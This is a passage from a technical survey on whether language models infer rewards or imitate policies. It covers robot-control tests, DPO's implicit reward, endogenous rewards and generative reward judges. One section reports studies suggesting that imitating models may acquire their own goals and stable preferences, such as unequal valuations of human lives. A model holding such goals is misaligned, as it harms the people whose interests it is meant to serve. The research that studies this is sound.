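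Newer models can carry more over from practice. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practiced a task for five episodes in a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and kept only the files it had written, such as notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each from a copy of those files. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in the ARC tests, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but no model got all the laundry into the washing machine.

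These results are hard to compare because the models controlled different things.

| Test | What the model controlled | What it could learn from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, simple control | forces at each step, or a Python controller | its earlier attempts | newer models gained most on later attempts |
| Berman and colleagues, four-legged robot | speed and turning, through a trained walking policy | the current run, or practice runs on one task | 3 to 15 percent on invisible walls for two recent models |
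| Berman and colleagues, robot arm | motions of the gripper | the current run | 0 to 5.5 percent of household tasks completed |
| Artificial Analysis, humanoid | the humanoid, through a coding agent | files from five practice episodes | 61 percent for the best model |

In the tests by Berman and colleagues, no model could make a humanoid stand up from the floor when it had to control the joints itself. In Artificial Analysis' test, every model walked the same type of humanoid to its goal in every navigation episode. A difference this large probably reflects the interface as well as four months of progress, so the rise from 5.5 to 61 percent doesn't measure how much models improved at adapting.

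*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) gave GPT Astra a still higher-level interface, a library of ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Using these skills and a memory of where it had seen things, a real G1 tidied a kitchen it had never been in, without further training. When an action failed, the model could revise its next decision, but the skills controlled the movements.

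华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a small experiment that isolates the effect of memory. A robot fitting blocks into a box succeeded in all four layouts with the full system and in two without the history of its actions. In the two failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. The clone at the missing bridge fails in the same way because its input, too, has no record that the last step didn't work. Four layouts are too few to say how often this happens.

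Better robot control can come from training as well as from better adaptation in context. Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra ranks far higher than its coding ability would predict, and Playground believes developers have been fine-tuning their models for robots. If so, part of the improvement comes from changes to the weights. Adaptation at this level is also slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation.

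### Does adaptation remove the need for a reward?

Adaptation may include reward inference, with the model working out what someone wants and planning how to get it within a single run. The third premise (an observer can recover the reward) and the fourth (a planner can find a good policy for it) would then still hold, with the model as both observer and planner. If the model instead learns from its own attempts without inferring what someone wants, it has no use for a reward recovered from that person's behavior, and adaptation would replace reward inference.

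Algorithm Distillation and DPT support the first conclusion only in a limited sense. They avoid re-optimization, but the environment gives them the reward as a number, so they never infer it from behavior. In ARC-AGI-3 the model must infer the goal, but from sparse rewards and its own experiments, not from a demonstrator. Ng and Russell proposed IRL for tasks where nobody can write the reward down, and none of these experiments covers such a task.

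DPT's link to posterior sampling supports the idea that the model plans internally. DPT predicts the same actions as an agent that tracks which environments are still possible and knows the best policy for each. But this match doesn't show that the network performs those steps. The planning took place during training, when someone computed the optimal actions, and the network may have learned to map experience directly to those actions.

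Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem in 2025 that goes further. It applies to agents that can pursue many different goals, including long ones, in a fully observed environment with finitely many states. If such an agent reaches every goal nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its policy approximately determines the environment's transition probabilities. The maximum error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goals' length.

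The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent must step left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If its choice switches from right to left when k reaches 70, an observer can infer from the policy alone that the probability is about 0.7. The policy of an agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't have to reveal such probabilities.

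IRL tries to infer the reward from a policy and a transition law, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the transition law from a policy and its goals. Their result supports the claim that a sufficiently general agent has what it needs for planning. It isn't evidence for or against the third premise, because the agent is given its goals and doesn't infer them. "Contains a world model" here means that an observer could compute one from the agent's choices, which doesn't require a separate model inside the network. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to an agent that has learned to reach one goal in one new game.

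Behavioral foundation models show that a network with fixed weights can act on a new reward without any re-optimization. The best-known type, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, learns two functions from recorded transitions without using a reward. B(s) describes a state with a list of numbers. F(s, a, z) predicts which states the agent will visit if it takes action a and then follows the policy labeled z. To use the model, an engineer writes a reward r and computes

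z = average of r(s) B(s) over the recorded states

The agent then takes the action that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z, which estimates the expected return. Motivo, a model that Meta released in December 2024, controls a simulated humanoid this way and accepts rewards, target poses or recordings of movements as prompts. Given a recording, it computes z from the recorded states, which comes close to inferring a reward from behavior in one step.

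These models still use a reward, which they receive as the prompt. The product F · z has the same structure as Abbeel and Ng's product of reward weights and feature totals, so when the goal changes, the model replaces z and keeps F. But F depends on the transition law in the recordings. After a flood, it would still predict that the bridge leads across the river, and the agent would walk to the gap however good the reward was. Maksim Bobrin and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that such models fail when the transition law changes, and improved them by adding a transformer that infers the new law from recent experience. So a fixed network can handle both a new reward and a new transition law, but the designers had to provide for each separately.

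### A test that would separate the two accounts

High scores in new environments can't show which account is right, because both predict them. A better test would change the transition dynamics after the model has found the goal, and then stop giving rewards.

In Dark Room, for example, experimenters could let the agent play until it reliably reached the goal, then swap the controls so that "left" moves it up, and let it learn the new controls in a part of the room away from the goal. A model that represents the goal separately from the way to get there should go straight to the goal on its next trip, while one that has only learned how successful histories usually continue should go wrong until new rewards correct it. The training histories must not contain this kind of swap, since a stored response to a familiar swap would look just like planning.

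GPT-6 Astra's programs for the maze game suggest that it would pass. It added combat and patrols to its model of the rules and kept using the part that found routes. But it could run code in that harness, and it kept receiving rewards. The failures on invisible walls and on the harder hallway course suggest that the models of early 2026 would often have failed with a robot. The answer may therefore differ between models, and for the same model between a game and a robot.

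A test of whether the model infers a reward from behavior must replace the rewarded trials with a demonstration. The model would be shown the walker crossing the bridge several times, then act after the flood without any reward. It should go to the gap if it only continues the pattern, but could take the detour if it has inferred what the walker wants. However, the crossings don't show how much arriving is worth, so the model would have to infer that value from pretraining data about people and their errands.

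Experimenters could measure that value by lengthening the detour until the model stays at home. If it accepts detours of up to 9 steps and refuses those of 11, it acts as if arriving were worth about 10 steps. If the same value also predicts its choices when a ferry or a steep path replaces the detour, the model is using something that works like a transferable reward. If each new route gives a different value, even though the penalty per step is the same, the model has adapted without one.

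## The reward that every policy implicitly defines

Every policy is optimal for some reward, which can be computed from the policy with a short formula, so copying a policy also yields a reward. With unlimited data and a single environment, it therefore makes no difference whether one infers the reward or copies the policy. The two approaches differ when the transition law changes, and when networks trained on limited data must score responses unlike those in their training data.

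### Reading the reward off the policy

With a penalty of weight β for drifting from the reference model, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that nobody needs to compute it. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

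P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), with d = β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

DPO adjusts the policy π to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward.

Suppose β is 1 and fine-tuning makes one response twice as likely as before and another half as likely. Their implicit rewards are ln 2 and −ln 2, which differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, so the formula predicts that people prefer the first response 80 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, it predicts only 53 percent for the same change in probabilities. For the prediction to reach 80 percent at that setting, training would have to multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about a million.

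DPO weights each comparison by the probability that the formula assigns to the response the labeler rejected, so comparisons that the policy still gets wrong count more. The weight starts at 50 percent, because every implicit reward is zero before training, and falls to 20 percent once the policy predicts the labeler's choice with 80 percent confidence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

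They also prove that for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the converse, that a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the same penalty, as long as the reference model could have produced every response that the policy can. Even a model that answers every question with the same insult is optimal for its implicit reward, so having an implicit reward is no evidence that a model has learned what people want.

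### Log-probability as advantage

When behavior consists of many steps, the implicit reward of each step includes more than the true reward. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the state the agent was in. For the slightly random expert of the identifiability results, who maximizes reward plus λ times entropy, rearranging Cao and colleagues' formula gives

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)

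The right-hand side is the advantage, which is also the true reward after potential shaping with the expert's value function v as the potential. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the corresponding result for DPO in *From r to Q*. For a single token, β log(π/π_ref) equals the token's reward plus the change in value it causes.

Both p and v depend on the environment where the expert acted, so log-probabilities reused as a reward elsewhere still depend on that environment. The table shows this for the walker at the river. It assumes the walker almost never leaves the best route, so the advantages are rounded to the values for a walker who never leaves it.

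| Step | True reward | Advantage while the bridge stood |
|---|---|---|
| start to the near end of the bridge | −1 | 0 |
| near end onto the bridge | −1 | 0 |
| bridge to the destination | 9 | 0 |
| near end back to the start | −1 | −2 |
| first two steps of the detour (each) | −1 | −2 |
| next four steps of the detour (each) | −1 | 0 |
| last step of the detour | 9 | 0 |

While the bridge stands, crossing it is the best plan under the rewards in both columns. After the flood, the true reward is −1 for each attempt to step forward at the near end, and going back to take the detour earns 2 in total. In the advantage column, each attempt earns 0 and going back to take the detour earns −6 in total. An agent that re-optimizes the advantage reward therefore keeps stepping forward at the gap, just like the clone, because that reward encodes only the policy.

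Subtracting the old values v would repair the reward, but the expert's behavior doesn't determine v. The problem doesn't come up in plain text generation, because the transition law is fixed and the potentials cancel when comparing two complete responses to the same prompt. It can come up when a software update breaks a command that a model has learned to use. The command's log-probability may stay high, so a reward made of log-probabilities would still favor it.

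### Two reward models from the same comparisons

A developer with preference comparisons and a language model can train either an explicit reward model, which scores the language model's internal representation of a response, or an implicit one. Both can represent the same preferences, but Swamy and colleagues found that explicit models ranked summaries better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already compared explicit and implicit reward models more broadly. They trained three language models on one of three preference datasets and tested them on the same dataset and on five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments on the training dataset, nearly a tie, and in more than 90 percent of those on the other datasets. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3 percent on average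 and by 7 percent at most.

The difference affected the policies trained with these rewards. Lin, Seto and colleagues took a small Gemma model that had been through one round of DPO, had it write new responses, labeled them with one of the reward models, and ran DPO again. After two such rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

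*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them. This refutes a popular explanation, that the implicit model has the harder task because raising its reward for a correct answer also raises the probability of writing that answer. The model has to raise the relative probability of correct answers, but their absolute probability can remain tiny. With β = 1, scoring every correct answer ln 4 above every incorrect one requires at most a fourfold increase in the total probability of correct answers. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one while writing a correct answer four times in a billion.

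Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model, to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit one 98.0 percent. But when the implicit model was asked to write routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

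### Words and meanings

Razin and colleagues instead trace the gap to how training on one response changes the scores of others. In an explicit model, a training step raises the score of a new response if its internal representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. These representations reflect meaning, so the change can carry over to a response with entirely different words. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer takes probability from "Certainly", even though both express agreement.

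Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models on them, starting from four language models. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent correctly. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

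Such a small set of responses makes memorizing words unusually easy, so the researchers repeated the comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat comparisons. Each explicit model and its implicit counterpart had the same data, loss function and initial language model. The explicit models were usually more accurate on ordinary test responses, paraphrases, and translations into French and Spanish, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming. Training on mathematics and testing on chat and programming gave the same pattern, except that both kinds of model were nearly perfect on new mathematics problems from the training dataset.

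The results of Lin, Seto and colleagues don't fully fit this pattern. When they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, the explicit model did better, even though the subject had changed. Their comparison was less tightly controlled, since the two kinds of model had different learning rates and the implicit ones made two passes through the data instead of one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, an implicit model averaged 55.4 and a strong explicit one 70.0, but they were also trained on different data.

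Swamy and colleagues found little or no benefit from training on a reward in two cases, two-word summaries and ROUGE-L. They concluded that judging was hardly simpler than writing in those cases. The work of Razin and colleagues suggests that reliance on particular words could explain both results equally well, since two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase and ROUGE-L depends on the exact words. A test to separate the two explanations would need long responses that are easy to write but can be worded in many ways.

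An explicit reward therefore transfers better to new wording than an implicit one does. This advantage comes from how the network computes the score, not from separating what people want from how to get it. None of these experiments changed a transition law.

### Is a general reward model already inside?

DPO's implicit reward comes from people's comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim, that a powerful general reward model is present in any language model trained to predict the next token, even before anyone collects comparisons. They start from the network's logits, the raw scores that it gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. If a logit measures the total future reward of choosing a token, then the reward of that token alone is

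r̂(s, a) = logit(s, a) − V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp(logit(s, a))

They call this the endogenous reward. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is

log π(y | x) + V(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so ranking responses by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by the probability the model assigns them. Li, Xu and colleagues note that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward.

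The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) names two assumptions behind the claim. The first, that each token leads to a definite next state, is true of text. The second, that the training data are nearly optimal demonstrations, is doubtful for web text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A policy that perfectly imitated what people write would repeat the misconception half the time, and the endogenous reward would be as high for it as for the truth.

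Even if every writer pursued a goal well, the copy could misrepresent all of them. Suppose half the writers on a question favor one side and half favor the other, with the probabilities in the table. The last column shows the average of the two groups' rewards, using each group's log-probabilities as its reward.

| Answer | First group | Second group | Copied model | Average reward of the groups |
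|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | −2.41 |
| compromise | 19% | 19% | 19% | −1.66 |
| against | 1% | 80% | 40.5% | −2.41 |

The compromise has the highest average reward because each group strongly dislikes the other's answer. But the copied model writes it least often, so the endogenous reward ranks it last.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward predicts a single optimal writer's preferences with an error of at most αHε/2. Here H is the length of the response, α is the writer's randomness, and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For a 500-token response with α = 1, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.004, and training controls only the average error on the training text. They concede that nobody could recover the true reward even from full knowledge of the writer's policy.

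Their main experiment used RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, an explicit model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |

The overall scores are nearly equal, though the explicit model scored higher in three of the four areas. Matching it without further training is still impressive, but the endogenous reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on preferences. The result shows that an instruction-tuned model's probabilities can rank responses well, but not whether next-token prediction alone would have been enough.

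The same model's endogenous reward also varied greatly with the instruction. It picked the preferred academic response 77 percent of the time with a prompt about academic writing, but only 30 percent of the time, worse than guessing, with a prompt about entertainment. Li, Xu and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and it is one for personalization. It also means that the model contains many rewards and a person selects one by writing an instruction.

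They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. The formula suggests that the training makes the model concentrate on responses it already favored, which helps when the most probable solution is also correct. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the original model is already the best policy for this reward, so training would change nothing. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the single most probable response. The choice of model weakens the evidence further, because Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 points on one of these benchmarks, MATH-500, from training on random rewards.

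Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *Beyond Imitation* because they started with four models that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned each on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy halfway through. The reward for a token was its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. They subtracted the second term because plain log-probabilities are never positive, so maximizing their sum would favor short answers. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and they changed the answer to multiply by 2.2 instead. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and hardly changed for most of the other tokens.

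Reinforcement learning with this reward produced better responses than the fine-tuned models did, using the same prompts and demonstrations. A model trained only by imitation therefore contains some useful information about response quality. But most of these demonstrations were answers from stronger language models, which fit the assumption of near-optimal data much better than web text does, and the test didn't involve new conditions.

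### A claim of uniqueness

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in *LC-ERD*. They acknowledge that rewards that differ only by shaping produce the same policy, but argue that language models avoid this ambiguity. A model has to turn its logits into probabilities that add up to one, which is supposed to fix the shaping potential and leave a "unique minimal-norm reward", the smallest reward that fits the data.

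A model that chooses between two final tokens with equal probability refutes this. Its logits could both be 0 or both be 5, because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. No value follows a final token, so the endogenous reward of each token equals its logit, which is 0 in one case and 5 in the other. Training on text cannot distinguish the two cases. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had pointed out this free parameter in 2024.

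Requiring the logits to be log-probabilities would remove this freedom. Both rewards would then be −0.69, although rewards of 0 are smaller in magnitude and fit the same behavior. A rule that selects the smallest reward would also give a unique result. But as with Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards, the uniqueness would come from the rule and would not be evidence of what the writers wanted.

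Li, Vu and colleagues run into a related difficulty. They say that demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping, then prove that the error in the reward is at most a multiple of the error in the policy. The proof assumes a penalty on rewards that has a single minimum, and takes the ideal reward to be that minimum. But the minimum depends only on the penalty, so the ideal reward would be the same for every expert.

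Chen, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious about the endogenous reward. They write that it measures how likely a line of reasoning is, not whether it is sound, so it can reward plausible errors. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those whose final answers pass a check, and rewards steps that agree with the solutions it kept. The check adds information about correctness that the model's probabilities lack. They report gains of 8.5 to 14.2 percent in reasoning accuracy over the plain endogenous reward.

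### Do imitators take on their demonstrators' goals?

Every policy has an implicit reward, so we can't use it to determine whether an imitator has goals in the everyday sense. That depends on behavior. Someone who wants to cross a river, for example, looks for another way when the bridge is out. Russell has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that imitators may well acquire such goals. People write to persuade, sell or win affection, and a network that learns to reproduce their words may come to pursue the same ends itself.

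Inferring a reward doesn't automatically avoid this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that if a robot watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers, it will try to get coffee for itself. People want a robot that brings them coffee. To do that, the robot has to treat the reward as the person's rather than its own, which neither plain IRL nor cloning requires.

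Cloning also combines many people's goals, and the preceding text determines whose goals the model's output reflects. A model may act as if it wanted a sale when continuing a sales letter, or a refund when continuing a complaint. The academic and entertainment prompts similarly affected the endogenous reward. Russell's concern would be more serious if some goals persisted regardless of the prompt.

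*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is the best-known evidence for stable preferences in language models. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical utility to each outcome, much as the Bradley-Terry formula fits scores to responses. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities explained its choices. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

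Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell disputed such conclusions the same year in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' stated preferences changed with the format of the question, and that forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference. When GPT-4o was also allowed to say it was indifferent, the unequal valuation of lives largely disappeared. This undermines the finding about lives more than the general one, because random answers alone would not make larger models more consistent.

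A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may not act on the preferences it states, or find another way to the same outcome if the usual one is blocked. Consistent answers also don't show where the preferences came from. Most of the strongest models in *Utility Engineering* were chat models with preference fine-tuning, so their preferences could reflect the labelers' comparisons rather than the goals of the people whose text they had imitated.

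## Language models that judge in words as reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that is asked directly whether a response is good. It reads a prompt and a response and writes a judgment, and the score comes from the judgment's text or from the probability the model gives to a word such as "Yes". An implicit reward instead measures how likely a language model is to write the response. The developer of a generative reward model describes the task in ordinary language, and the model applies that description using knowledge from pretraining.

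### From a question to a score

The simplest version comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. They put the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after a problem x and a solution y, and use as the score

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, question)

Training is ordinary next-word prediction. The right next word is "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one.

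In a second version, the judge first writes a step-by-step check v of the solution and then answers the same question. Different checks can reach different verdicts, so the score is an average over K of them, usually 32:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ, question)

An explicit reward model has a separate output, called a scoring head, that gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds no information.

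In one of their examples, the judge's written checks caught a mistake that a scoring head missed. In the problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20 percent discount. The solution treats $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, and so prices them at $8 instead of $16. The scoring head gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, and the judge gave it an average of 0.0015.

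### Criteria for each prompt

Many requests have no single correct answer, so the judge needs criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that these can come from people, another model or the judge itself.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, chose the last option for their judge, DeepSeek-GRM. It writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses by those principles, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. Each run produces somewhat different principles, so the researchers add up each response's scores from several runs. With 32 runs, the total can range from 32 to 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a single score.

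*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that first classifies the request. For chat, it writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and compares two responses against it. For mathematics and programming, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. It then names the better response.

A rubric can also produce a number. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives a score s between 0 and 1, and the rubric's reward is the average weighted by importance w:

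R = Σ w · s / Σ w

For the student's email about a late assignment, "apologizes politely" might have weight 3 and get 4 points, while "explains the delay" has weight 2 and gets 2 points. These points scale to 1 and 0.5, so the reward is (3 · 1 + 2 · 0.5)/5 = 0.8.

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 learn from labeled comparisons, as scoring heads do, but their training ends with reinforcement learning. RM-R1 receives a reward of 1 for naming the response labeled as preferred and −1 otherwise. Chen and colleagues write that they treat the reward model "as if it is a policy model".

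Developers of large models have adopted similar methods. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers report using a generative reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and GLM-5's developers define criteria such as creativity and coherence for chat data. Several newer designs change how the judge reasons. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning only where it seems necessary, which saves computation. *Rationale Matters* (2026) uses a second model to steer a judge of images and text toward more specific criteria. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) argues against the trend toward ever longer reasoning, because the best form of reasoning depends on the task.

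### Results on new subjects

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether such judges transfer to harder material. They trained a judge with 9 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, then had it choose among 32 solutions to each of 500 high-school competition problems. The share of problems solved rose from 28 to 44.6 percent, and on abstract algebra questions it rose from 37.9 to 53.5 percent. However, the judge's scores were less certain on this material. It gave one faulty competition solution 0.438, the score that would result if 14 of its 32 checks had missed the error. A scoring head trained on the same grade-school problems gave that solution 0.827.

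Liu and colleagues compared their judge with a scoring head trained from the same model, Gemma-2-27B, on all the compatible training data. The table gives accuracy in percent on four reward-model benchmarks. PPE Correctness consists of tasks with verifiable answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
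| One written judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 written judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| 32 judgments, better half kept | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The written judgments did better on two benchmarks and worse on two, including the one with verifiable answers. The best overall result also depended on a separate model with a scoring head, which selected half of the 32 judgments to keep.

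Having the judge solve the problem first seems to help where critiques alone fall short. On RM-Bench, the largest RM-R1 judges reached up to 91.8 percent in mathematics and 74.1 percent in programming, compared with previous bests of 73 and 63. But their training data included comparisons from both subjects, so neither subject was new to them. On RewardBench, a 70-billion-parameter model with a scoring head still did better than RM-R1, scoring 95.1 percent compared with 91.4.

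Razin and colleagues tested the effect of the question format alone by adding judges to their comparison of explicit and implicit reward models. These judges write no reasoning, and their score is the probability they assign to "Yes". The table gives average accuracy in percent for six small language models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scoring head | Probability of "Yes" | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
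| chat | new chat prompts | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| chat | paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| chat | mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| mathematics | another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| mathematics | chat and programming | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

Their main conclusions about explicit reward models also apply to these judges. A judge is trained to answer "Yes" to every good response, so the response's exact words matter much less than for an implicit reward model, and the judges are more robust to rewording.

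Putting the question in words doesn't help much with new subjects. After training on chat, the judges correctly ranked 49.7 percent of the pairs in RewardBench's mathematics section, no better than guessing. So the better results on new material probably come more from the written reasoning and the underlying model's skill at the task than from putting the question in words.

### A reward function, or one more use of the policy?

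These systems can be read as using a policy to supply the reward, since the judge is a language model that learned most of what it knows by imitation. The judge's strengths follow those of the model it starts from. Of the two largest RM-R1 judges, both with 32 billion parameters, the one built on a model trained for reasoning scored higher on RM-Bench (83.9 to 79.1), and the one built on an ordinary instruction-following model scored higher on RMB (73.0 to 69.8). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training them to reason can strengthen this bias.

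The other reading is that judging remains a separate function, which developers can freeze, inspect and apply to other policies. A judge that scores one response at a time fits the definition of a reward function. If its weights and the question stay fixed, its average score depends only on the prompt and the response, however the network computes it.

Some judges don't meet this definition. RM-R1 only compares two responses at a time, so it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, and no set of scores fits that ranking. DeepSeek-GRM scores each response separately, but it processes all the responses together, so one response's score can depend on the others.

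Inspection also has limits, because a judge can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. The final stage of training rewards the verdict and not the reasoning. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they collected training examples by revealing the best response in the prompt. The critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

Written criteria are easier to separate from the model that wrote them. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes a rubric for each request, and a model from another company, GPT-4.1-mini, applies it to produce the training reward. Liu and colleagues gave a Gemma model principles written by GPT-4o, which raised its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 59.1 to 68.0 percent. Principles that Gemma wrote for itself raised it only to 64.0 percent. The test favors GPT-4o's principles, however, because Liu and colleagues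 had kept only those that led to the right verdict on the same questions.

### One judge for several policies

If judging is a separate function, the same judge should work for unseen policies, including ones from other model families. It can either select among a policy's responses or provide the reward for training it.

There is fairly good evidence that these judges can select among another model's solutions. When Zhang and colleagues used a Gemma model to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73 to 93.4 percent. This is a weak test of whether a judge works independently of the model it judges, since Google developed both models and Gemini wrote the checks the judge learned from. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* covers many more pairs of models and finds that a judge from a different family often helps more than one from the same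 family, and especially more than a model judging itself.

*MASPRM* (2025) provides another cross-family result, although its reward model scores the steps of cooperating agents and doesn't judge in words. The reward model was trained on the attempts of Qwen agents, then used without retraining to guide a search over the steps of Llama agents. Accuracy was 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than when the Llama agents' own probabilities guided the search. In a separate test on new datasets, the reward model kept 54 to 59 percent of the gain that training on those datasets would have given.

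Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy changes and starts to write responses unlike those the judge learned from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results drop significantly when the reward model and the policy start from different models or are trained on different prompts. In one case the reward model came from Llama Instruct and the policy from Tulu, which builds on Llama, so even closely related models may not match. The starting model mattered most, and reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy that started from a different model. The reward models tested were probably all scoring heads, so a judge that writes out its judgments might do better.

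Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judges that give their verdicts in words to train policies to write short stories, but all their models belong to the Qwen3 family. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the reference for quality, and smaller judges learned from its verdicts. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice.

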